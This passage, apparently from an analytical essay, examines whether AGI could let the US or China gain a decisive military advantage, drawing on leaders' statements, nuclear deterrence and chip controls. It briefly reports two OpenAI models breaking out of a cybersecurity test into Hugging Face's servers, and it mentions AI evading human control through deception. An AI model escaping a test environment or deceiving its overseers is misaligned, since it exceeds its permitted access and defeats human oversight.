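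Sytsma ran thousands of simulations under a wide range of assumptions. In some the leader gained lasting economic dominance, and in others the follower caught up. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce lasting dominance, but reinvested profits could also produce it more slowly. The follower was much more likely to catch up if it acted while the gap was still small. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and never escapes control, and both assumptions probably overstate the leader's advantage. It also models only wealth, and if Fearon is right, wealth alone does not give a country control over a nuclear power.

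### Recent evidence

The case for a decisive advantage rests partly on cyberattacks, and recent progress has made that part more plausible. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model showed AI can discover weaknesses in software. He thinks a country could use such weaknesses to confuse or delay a rival's early-warning systems, or to make the rival trust them less, though he doubts anyone could hack those systems outright.

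A state with such a model could probably do enormous damage to a rival's companies. Nuclear command systems would be much harder to reach, because a government can isolate its most important systems from outside networks, which a company usually cannot do. An AI might break the encryption on the remaining radio links, but no mathematical discovery could break the codes in Fearon's printed tables if they are truly random, kept secret and used only once.

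The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months. This supports the argument that followers can stay close. But the comparison covers only public models, and American companies have stronger ones they have not released. If the arithmetic of an intelligence explosion is right, a lead of some months is also about what a country would need to gain a decisive advantage.

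Computing power may matter more in the long run. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that there are more than five million AI chips in the United States. American export controls limit what China can buy, but Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened them, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions. If AI research came to depend on running millions of automated researchers, a shortage of chips would make it hard for China to keep up, even with a stolen model. An American lead that looks small today could therefore widen, provided the controls held.

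### Could superintelligence do what nobody can foresee?

Fearon's critics say he is trying to predict the unpredictable. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also accuse Fearon of discounting a threat because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses were dangerous before modern medicine even though they were hard to conceive of then.

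Fearon replies that if an AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy AI research everywhere at once, including one's own, because no government could be trusted with such power either. That is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited powers, but it doesn't show that p is zero. Some of the limits he describes would apply even to a superintelligence, which couldn't guess the result of a private coin toss any better than anyone else. Others, such as the difficulty of tracking submarines, are judgements about engineering, and faster research might overturn some of them.

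A small p might still be too low to justify an attack. In the earlier example, where the cost of war was 4, a leader would attack only if he put p above 0.1. At 0.05, the left side of the rule is 2, which is less than 4, so he would do better to leave the rival alone.

### A temporary advantage

A country might also gain a real but temporary advantage. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. That advantage ended without a nuclear strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines a more dangerous case, in which the United States had a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The Americans would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets caught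 up, and the Soviets to attack before the Americans did. In reality, progress was slow enough for each side to protect its forces. Lalwani concedes that a very fast AI takeoff could change her conclusion.

Fearon doubts that even a much better chance of success would lead to a planned nuclear strike, because few leaders would see a political gain worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. Such an attack would be preemptive and would target missiles and submarines. Deciding to launch it would be different from deciding to bomb a data centre years earlier to keep the balance from shifting.

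The earlier decision depends on what a leader expects his rival to be able to do, and experts cannot tell him. Nobody Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Some of them might be convinced by a rival's preparations. Thousands of satellites and interceptors would take years to build and would be hard to hide, which would give a threatened state time for the countermeasures Fearon describes. Pimpale expects such a state to build more missiles and rely more on launching them at the first warning, but also to start targeting the AI and chip industries that made the project possible.

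## What have US presidents and senior officials said is at stake?

A president will act on what he believes about AGI, whatever it turns out to be capable of. Since 2023, American presidents and senior officials have mostly described losing the AI race as losing first place to China, along with the wealth and military strength that go with it. When they have talked about survival, they have usually meant AI that escapes control or helps terrorists make weapons, which would be dangerous whoever built it. Two possible exceptions are Vice President JD Vance, who once wondered aloud whether Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Donald Trump, who said repeatedly in 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins".

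### Biden's promise and peril

Joe Biden's early remarks on AI were about losing control of it. In June 2023 he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that some of the scientists he had met were worried that AI could overtake human thinking and planning. On 30 October he signed an executive order that began by describing AI's potential for "both promise and peril". It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The order focused mostly on models that could help amateurs make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

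Some of these dangers threaten survival, but none depends on China getting ahead. They belong under the attack rule's separate term for AI that escapes its makers' control, and they give a president as much reason to worry about a lab in California as about one in Beijing.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She then asked whether it wasn't also existential for a pensioner to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She used "existential" so broadly that she probably wasn't thinking about what would justify a war.

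China became more prominent a year later. In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden warned that if the government did not move quickly to use AI, the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University the same day and said that the United States could have the best AI models and still lose if its competitors deployed theirs faster. This is a fear of falling behind, and it fits badly with a belief in decisive advantage, because someone who thought the first country to build AGI would dominate the world would worry less about how quickly the Pentagon adopted AI software.

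As the Biden administration left office in January 2025, Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, called it "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI", both to make AI serve the public and to protect national security. In his farewell address the next evening, Biden called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and said that America, not China, must lead its development.

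Sullivan was the most alarmed. He told Axios that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. By catastrophe he meant lethal weapons in many more hands, mass unemployment and widespread misinformation. He treated the race with China as a second problem, and did not say that losing it would end American independence.

In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, described what the White House had expected. He thought extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's second term, even if they fell slightly short of AGI, which he defined as AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. He expected the country that built them to gain large economic, military and intelligence advantages. His examples included finding weaknesses in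 an enemy's software and analysing far more satellite images than human analysts could. Those abilities would matter a great deal in a crisis, but they fall far short of enabling a disarming strike.

Buchanan's account is good evidence that people in the White House expected more from AI than its documents indicated. But he was defending policies he had worked on, and he was describing his and his colleagues' views, which may have been more specific than Biden's.

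### Dominance

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed an executive order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

Vance explained the new approach at the Paris AI summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He spent most of the speech on prosperity, including jobs, growth and European rules that burdened American companies. But he also warned other governments that buying technology from authoritarian regimes could mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

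He went further in May, when Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him in an interview whether the American government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. "And then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?" he asked.

This is the closest any senior American official in this period came to saying that the country could lose its independence if China led. Taken with the Paris speech, "mediated" suggests that everyone would depend on technology that Beijing controls, though Vance may have meant something more like conquest. Either would make L, the feared loss, much larger than losing export markets would. He clearly assumed that China would misuse its advantage, so u is high. But he was asking a question in a conversation, just after saying he did not know the answer. He was also arguing against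 a pause, and a leader can think a Chinese lead would be terrible and conclude only that America should build faster.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, compared competition over AI to the space race. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". By this reasoning, a country wins by having the most people use its chips, models and software, and need not build AGI first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the introduction with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and David Sacks, then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

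Sacks rejected the case for a decisive advantage almost explicitly. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives" of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and become a godlike superintelligence, had been wrong. He wrote that the leading models were instead performing at similar levels. He measured victory over China by market share, meaning whether most of the world ran on American chips and models or on Huawei chips and Chinese models.

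A president who agreed with Sacks would put p very low. But Sacks based his argument on evidence from 2025, and a new model that pulled far ahead of the rest would undermine it.

Later documents kept the language of dominance. In the November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, Trump wrote that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" (text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, and so did Chris Wright, the energy secretary, in remarks quoted by ExecutiveGov. Wright seems to have been talking about the size of the effort, rather than suggesting that AI would be as decisive a weapon as the atomic bomb was in 1945. He also mentioned the Apollo programme, and the goals he gave were global leadership in AI and a "new golden era of American discovery".

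In his December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump wrote that AI leadership would promote American security and "dominance across many domains". The order was meant to stop US states from regulating AI, so he had a domestic reason to make the race sound urgent.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department as secretary of war, described military AI as a race in a January 2026 strategy memorandum. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that did not fully share its users' goals. Like Sullivan, he worried that the armed forces would adopt AI too slowly, but the two men disagreed about how cautious they could be.

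### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump talked about AI far more in 2026. On 2 June he signed an order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It begins with the claim that the United States continues to lead the world in AI.

In a CNBC interview at the start of July, Trump said that AI was "much bigger than the internet". IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reports him as saying that the leading country would gain "a decisive global advantage", but that phrase is the news agency's. The words it quotes from Trump are weaker and almost circular: "whoever's number one is going to really win the race".

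On 10 September, when several researchers and company leaders were calling for AI development to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI could cause human extinction. *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he replied, "No, I don't have any." He was concerned about losing to China, which he said would leave the United States in "a very bad position". He put the American lead at about a year, which he said people considered a lot.

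Three days later, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen, and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, also quote Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who said that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat". On the flight home, Trump denied that he was playing down the risks. He said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A week later he mocked the idea that robots would soon attack people, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

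On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and rejected any global control of the technology. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, takes the quotation from Fox News and notes that outlets transcribed parts of the speech differently.

After the summit at which he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported, Trump said on 29 September that the AI race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes his reason for not wanting to cooperate much with China: "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading." Reuters reported the same day, in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, that Trump thought governing AI jointly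 with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors.

### A new name for AI

The UN remark is far less alarming than it sounds because Trump, or at least his government, did not mean superintelligence in the usual sense. On 29 September he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, reports and policy documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that the new term covers whatever American law already defined as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which could include software that recommends films.

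Trump made the change because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. The order also gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a proper definition for Congress, so the technical meaning could still enter law.

Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that by renaming AI, Trump has stepped into a dispute between people who expect superintelligence to bring utopia and others who expect it to kill everyone. The new name may have that effect, but it is weak evidence of what Trump believes, since he could have picked it simply because it sounds impressive. In October he was still promoting the name, and wrote that people who refused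 to use it would be "THE ENEMY!"

In November Trump said he fully supported the development of "super intelligence" and would work with states that wanted it. His party had just done badly in the midterm elections, and many communities were trying to block data centres. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) reports that he praised the "riches" AI was bringing. He was warning the leaders about a loss of prosperity. At the end of the month he said that the term "super intelligence" would be mandatory in the United States, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (Sputnik, 2026).

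A foreign government could easily misread all this. RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что полностью поддерживает развитие "сверхинтеллекта" в США* (2026), a Russian state news agency report on Trump's support, uses the ordinary Russian word for superintelligence in its title, in quotation marks, although the headline on the article itself refers to "AI technologies". Chinese officials know about the new name, because the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it. But if an American president decided to race for superintelligence in the technical sense, it would now be hard for anyone to distinguish his announcement from a statement of support for data centres.

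### What does Trump mean by winning?

Some of his words do fit a belief in decisive advantage. He describes a contest with one winner, one loser and nothing in between, which sounds more like a war than an ordinary market, where second place is often profitable. "A very bad position" is also vague enough to include subjugation.

His comparisons suggest the opposite. He has said that AI will be bigger than the internet and the industrial revolution. Both changed the balance of power between countries, but neither let one country dictate to all the others permanently. The United States invented the internet, but China built its own giant internet companies and kept most of the American ones out. Britain industrialised first and became the strongest power in the world, but Germany and the United States had caught up within about a century.

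Trump also treats a one-year lead as comfortable. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion would see that lead as either decisive or dangerously thin, depending on how well he thought the laboratories could keep their secrets. Trump talks about it as something pleasant that he would like to keep. When he explained why he didn't want to work with Xi, he talked about products. Most likely, he thinks AI will bring whoever leads it enormous wealth and prestige, and has not thought much about whether it could defeat a nuclear power.

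Other leaders have made stronger claims and not acted on them. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". If he had believed this literally, he should have been terrified, because Russia was far behind and still is. Yet he did not attack any American or Chinese laboratory.

Even if Trump literally believes that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, he has little reason to attack while he thinks America is winning. If he is certain of that advantage but gives China only a 5 per cent chance of winning, p is 0.05, which in the earlier example was too low to justify an attack even at the lower cost of war. If China caught up and he raised its chance to 40 per cent, he would attack even at the higher cost.

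What he means has made little practical difference so far, but it would quickly matter if American intelligence agencies told a president that China had moved ahead. A president who had been speaking literally would have to consider war, while one who had been thinking of prestige and profits would be annoyed and might spend more money.

Trump has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", so the risk of losing control of AI gives him no reason to attack a Chinese project unless he thinks Chinese AI is dangerous in a way that American AI is not.

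### Has anyone threatened force?

When American presidents threaten a weapons programme, they usually make clear which country they mean, what it must not build, and what might happen if it does. In March 2012 Barack Obama said that his policy was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, not to contain a nuclear-armed Iran, and that he would use force if necessary. Donald Trump also said many times that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, and in June 2025 he bombed its nuclear facilities.

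In his remarks about the AI race in July and September 2026, Trump often named China as a competitor to outpace, but he set no limit on what it could build. He came closest to a threat in the CNBC interview, where he said his administration would "stop the player quickly and effectively" when "we think there's a bad player out there". He was talking about safeguards on AI and how little regulation he wanted, and the "player" sounds more like a reckless company or a hacker than the Chinese government.

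Vance, Sacks and Sullivan also made arguments about how to stay ahead. Vance used his fear of enslavement to explain why it would be too dangerous for America to stop developing AI, though such a fear would also be a natural reason to threaten a rival.

The absence of a threat in these remarks is weak evidence about secret plans. The American government has never officially admitted its part in Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and a president who wanted to sabotage a Chinese training run would have good reason to keep quiet beforehand. Silence is a bigger problem for deterrence, because MAIM depends on Chinese leaders expecting sabotage if they make a bid for superintelligence. American officials could warn them privately, but such a warning is harder to believe when the president has spent September telling the world that he intends to win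 by building faster.

### Public words and private beliefs

Politicians choose their words for an audience. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump supported the companies and their data centres, so he had a political reason to dismiss the dangers and talk about China. He might have done so whether he privately put the chance of a decisive advantage at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

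Political leaders in arms races often exaggerate threats and conceal what they know. In the late 1950s many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, said that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret spy flights that gave him good reason to doubt this, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. Public speeches therefore made the country's leaders seem more frightened than the president was.

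A statement is better evidence of what a speaker believes when it goes against the speaker's interests. Vance had little to gain from admitting that he didn't know whether America could pause. Sullivan was about to leave office and no longer needed to reassure voters, though he may have wanted credit for seeing the danger coming. It is reasonable to think Trump meant his denial of extinction risk, because it was awkward for him. Many voters were frightened, and he could easily have promised to look into the risk.

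Executive orders carry the president's authority, but officials draft them, and the president may not have read them closely. The word "dominance" in an order shows that the White House accepted the word, but not that the president has a view about submarines or missile defences. Interviews and impromptu remarks are closer to what he thinks, but they are careless, and Trump's favourite sentence about AI is vague enough to fit almost any belief.

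Chinese officials have to make the same guess from the same speeches. An official who focused on Trump's talk of products and riches would conclude that he wanted the US to sell more AI than China. A more suspicious official would notice that Trump had also said there would be a winner, a loser and no second place, and might wonder what the US planned to do to China after winning.

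## What have Chinese leaders said is at stake?

Chinese leaders have mostly described AI as a source of economic growth, and have complained that other countries are trying to keep it to themselves. They have also warned that AI might escape human control. The most alarming of these warnings appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, and did not come from Xi Jinping. In their main public statements since 2018, Chinese leaders have not said that an American AGI could let Washington dictate to China or bring down the Communist Party.

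There is much less evidence for China than for the United States. Unlike Trump, Xi does not answer reporters' questions about AI. In April 2025 he talked about AI to the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, called the official account of his remarks one of "precious few utterances" from him on the subject. That account was a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, so outsiders don't know what else he said.

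### Whose words count

Xi's speeches carry the most authority, followed by Xinhua's accounts of what he tells the Politburo. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council (the Chinese cabinet) also instruct officials through their plans. The premier and vice-premiers speak for the leadership but stay close to Xi's positions.

*Qiushi*'s authority is harder to judge. The Central Committee publishes it, and it prints Xi's speeches alongside essays by other writers that lack his authority. Its editors are unlikely to print anything they expect the leadership to dislike, but they may print things the leadership has never discussed. Ministries speak with authority on their own business. Professors, think tanks and military journals show which ideas are circulating in China, but they disagree with each other, so a foreign analyst can find one to support almost any theory about Beijing.

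The most authoritative texts are also the vaguest. Xi uses set phrases that officials nationwide have to be able to apply, whereas a professor can say exactly what he thinks superintelligence would do.

Translation can also make Xi's statements sound more threatening. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is a translation of Xinhua's account of the April 2025 meeting by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its introduction describes Xi as stressing the importance of China "achieving superiority in AI". The Chinese word translated as "superiority", *youshi*, can mean just "an advantage".

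The usual Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous too, because it can also mean "general-purpose AI". *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, 2025) applies it to today's large language models. The Politburo used the term in April 2023 when it told officials to attach importance to developing this kind of AI, and it may have been thinking of chatbots.

### Growth

Chinese leaders mention prosperity more than anything else. In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his fullest public statement on AI so far. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), he called AI "a new engine of world economic growth". Like Trump, he compared AI to earlier inventions, naming the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He also said that the core industries of China's "smart economy"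 were already worth at least a trillion yuan.

China's plans also emphasise adoption. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council wants AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Central Committee, in its recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), told the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Like Sullivan's worry about slow deployment, this focus is hard to reconcile with a belief in decisive advantage.

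Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI is delivering even economic growth. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an article in which Jiang Yuhao argues that enormous spending on AI has done little for productivity outside the technology sector, especially in America. Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the American AI bubble to burst. An official who agreed with them would see little to fear in an American lead, and might be pleased to see America spend so much on it.

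### Rank and exclusion

Xi has long cared about China's technological rank. At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, he called the technology strategically important for winning the initiative in global scientific competition. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* notes that the government had recently published a plan with AI targets running to 2030. At the second session, in April 2025, Xi called for better Chinese chips and software. He also said China must become self-reliant and use its system for mobilising resources nationwide, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025).

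In June 2014 Xi told a meeting of Chinese scientists that backward science and technology was one of the root causes of China's defeats in modern times. He meant the century after 1840, when Britain, Japan and other powers repeatedly beat China in war and took parts of its territory. A leader who reads history this way may think that a country that falls behind other powers will eventually have to fight for its survival. If Xi thinks this, he would set L, the loss he fears in the rule for attacking, higher than his words about growth suggest. But his remedy was for China to catch up in science and technology.

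Chinese leaders also describe the opposite danger, that others will stop China from catching up. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. A year later Xi announced that the organisation had been set up in Shanghai. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and criticised governments that apply the idea of national security too broadly. He clearly had US controls on chip exports in mind, though he didn't name the United States.

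This fear of containment also affects how Beijing responds to American warnings about AI safety. In September 2026, researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that AI might cause human extinction. Chinese officials had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Yet Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing seems to object less to the warnings than to a pause, which would leave the United States ahead.

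### The survival of the Party

None of these leaders has said in public that American AI could bring down the Party. They would have good reasons not to say so even if they believed it, because admitting it would make the Party look weak and show its enemies where it is vulnerable.

The best indirect evidence comes from a Politburo session in November 2025 about controlling the internet. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes that Xi still worried about online opinion but seemed to see AI more as a help to the Party's control than as a threat to it. Because this conclusion concerns AI inside China, which the Party regulates, it is weak evidence of what Xi would expect from a much more capable system controlled by the CIA.

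One passage in Xi's 2026 speech may point the other way. He said AI should not "erode or undermine" the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures. Chinese leaders often use such language to mean that the West should not impose its values on them, so he may have been worried about American models teaching American politics. Or he may just have been appealing to the developing countries in his audience. An argument that Xi fears subversion by AI would have to rely heavily on sentences like this one.

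Chinese commentators are more direct about American intentions, though they mostly discuss the two countries' relative rank. Mei Yang (2026), in *From 'Artificial Intelligence' to 'Super Intelligence'*, argues that Washington is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, writes that Washington treats AI as an important tool of national security. But Zhou thinks the gap between the two countries is narrowing. In the rule, a narrower gap lowers p, the chance that the American project yields a decisive advantage, whatever the Americans intend.

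### Losing control

Chinese officials have warned for years about the need to control AI, and their warnings have become stronger. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven most powerful men in the Party, said that nobody can accelerate confidently without reliable brakes. He also warned that reckless competition between countries could turn AI into a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Three months later, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

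In his 2026 speech, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, but he did not mention extinction. In the Chinese text, he ends by arguing that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it.

Others have said more than China's leaders. In early 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China Daily's English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), has a headline that ends "Better slow than sorry". Zeng described AGI as a tool at or near human level, and superintelligence as something closer to a living being, which people might be unable to understand or control.

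In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few days after OpenAI disclosed this, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's commentary *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). Zhong called the loss of control a real risk and blamed American policy, which he said pays too little attention to safety, but he rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI.

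On 16 November the journal itself published a long essay on governing AI. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay's term for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, is looser than the English. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean only a "burst" of intelligence.

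According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal evidently stood by the passage, because its website repeated it word for word eleven days later. The essay also quotes Xi's July speech at length, so it presents the warning as part of Xi's policy.

But Sheehan is judging how strong the words are and where they appeared, which doesn't show that Xi believes them. The warning takes up one sentence, and Qing Yuan spends far more space on the gap between rich and poor countries, export controls and the slowness of international negotiations. The proposals are also strangely mild for someone who thinks humanity may be in danger. They include safety red lines and emergency response systems, but Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by first working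 together on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay doesn't call for slowing down. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

If Xi does believe it, he would have a reason to fear AI that doesn't depend on who wins. Qing Yuan treats the danger as one that crosses borders and that no country can handle alone, which is an argument for cooperating with Washington. Zhong Yan's version is more worrying, because a leader who thought American laboratories were especially reckless would have a reason to stop them in particular. A writer on the Party's own website has already concluded that they are, based on one leak from an American laboratory.

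China's diplomacy fits the cooperative version better. Besides the safety channel, Xi and Trump agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said only that the two leaders had held "in-depth discussions" and that China "respects the U.S. formulation", meaning Trump's new name for AI (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Two months later, *Qiushi* was still using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

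After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found that China's record of the meeting was short and added little. Most of what the public knows about Xi's position in these talks therefore comes from Americans.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

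Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and thinks the story of this race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also point out that AI has not attracted the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Many people in Washington believe that China is racing, but they could be wrong about what Chinese leaders think.

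Xi called for open source and sharing in his July speech, and leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. A leader who believed that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage would be unlikely to want it freely available. But giving models away is also a good way for the country in second place to take customers from the country in first, and Beijing could stop it at any time.

People who think China is racing point to its AI labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real aim. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) cites an NBC News report that used Alibaba's new ambitions to challenge the common view that China cares only about practical applications. More recently, jacquesthibs reports, the Chinese developer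 Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and one with Xi Jinping the next month, and the state supports the AI industry with money and computing power. That support doesn't necessarily mean Chinese leaders share Liang's ambition to build AGI. They may want DeepSeek to succeed because it makes cheap models for factories and hospitals, embarrasses the United States and gives Chinese chipmakers a customer.

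Even China's AI companies may not expect the kind of AI that American strategists fear. jacquesthibs has the impression that they believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they expect AI that can do people's jobs, which would be worth trillions, but not AI that could find every American submarine. He also thinks their view could change quickly.

The public evidence suggests that Beijing wants to stay close to the frontier and get more use out of AI than anyone else, but has not staked everything on reaching AGI first. That evidence could be misleading. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946 but decided to build one in 1955. Nobody outside China can rule out a secret AGI project from speeches alone, although such a project would be harder to hide than it sounds, because it would need huge numbers of chips and many of the researchers who now work at well-known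 companies.

Rendall and colleagues also worry that the American story could come true. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing for a decisive advantage, they may decide that they have to race too. They would be reacting to what they think Americans believe, and could race even while doubting that such an advantage exists.

### Following instead of attacking

If China is not trying to win the race, it may also have little interest in stopping the United States from winning. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a fast follower, which fits the official texts quite well. A follower could act on Xi's instruction to put practical application first just as easily as the country in the lead could.

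Following also gives a leader more to lose by attacking. In the earlier example, an attack was worthwhile because it averted an expected loss of 8 and the war caused a loss of 4. Suppose a Chinese leader also expected to gain 6 by copying American AI, and an attack would forfeit that gain. He would then lose 10 to avert a loss of 8, so he would do better to leave the American laboratories alone and keep learning from their papers.

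Following American companies works only while China can keep up. If those companies stopped publishing, guarded their models well and pulled years ahead, the benefit of copying them would disappear as the danger grew. A leader who had been happy to follow could change his mind within months, and observers could not predict the change from his earlier speeches.

Chinese leaders issue warnings when they want a rival to know what would make them fight. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 sets out the conditions under which China would use "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan, and Xi has repeatedly refused to rule out force there. His main speeches on AI contain no similar warning. He has complained about American chip controls for years without saying that any American AI system would be intolerable, so an American president would have to guess where China's limit is.

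## What do government actions show about how seriously leaders take AGI?

Neither the United States nor China has acted as if the other's AGI threatened its survival. The United States has allowed AI chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, and China has discouraged its own companies from buying the chips. Both have made real sacrifices over AI, but mostly the kind that countries make to lead an important industry.

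### What would a frightened leader pay?

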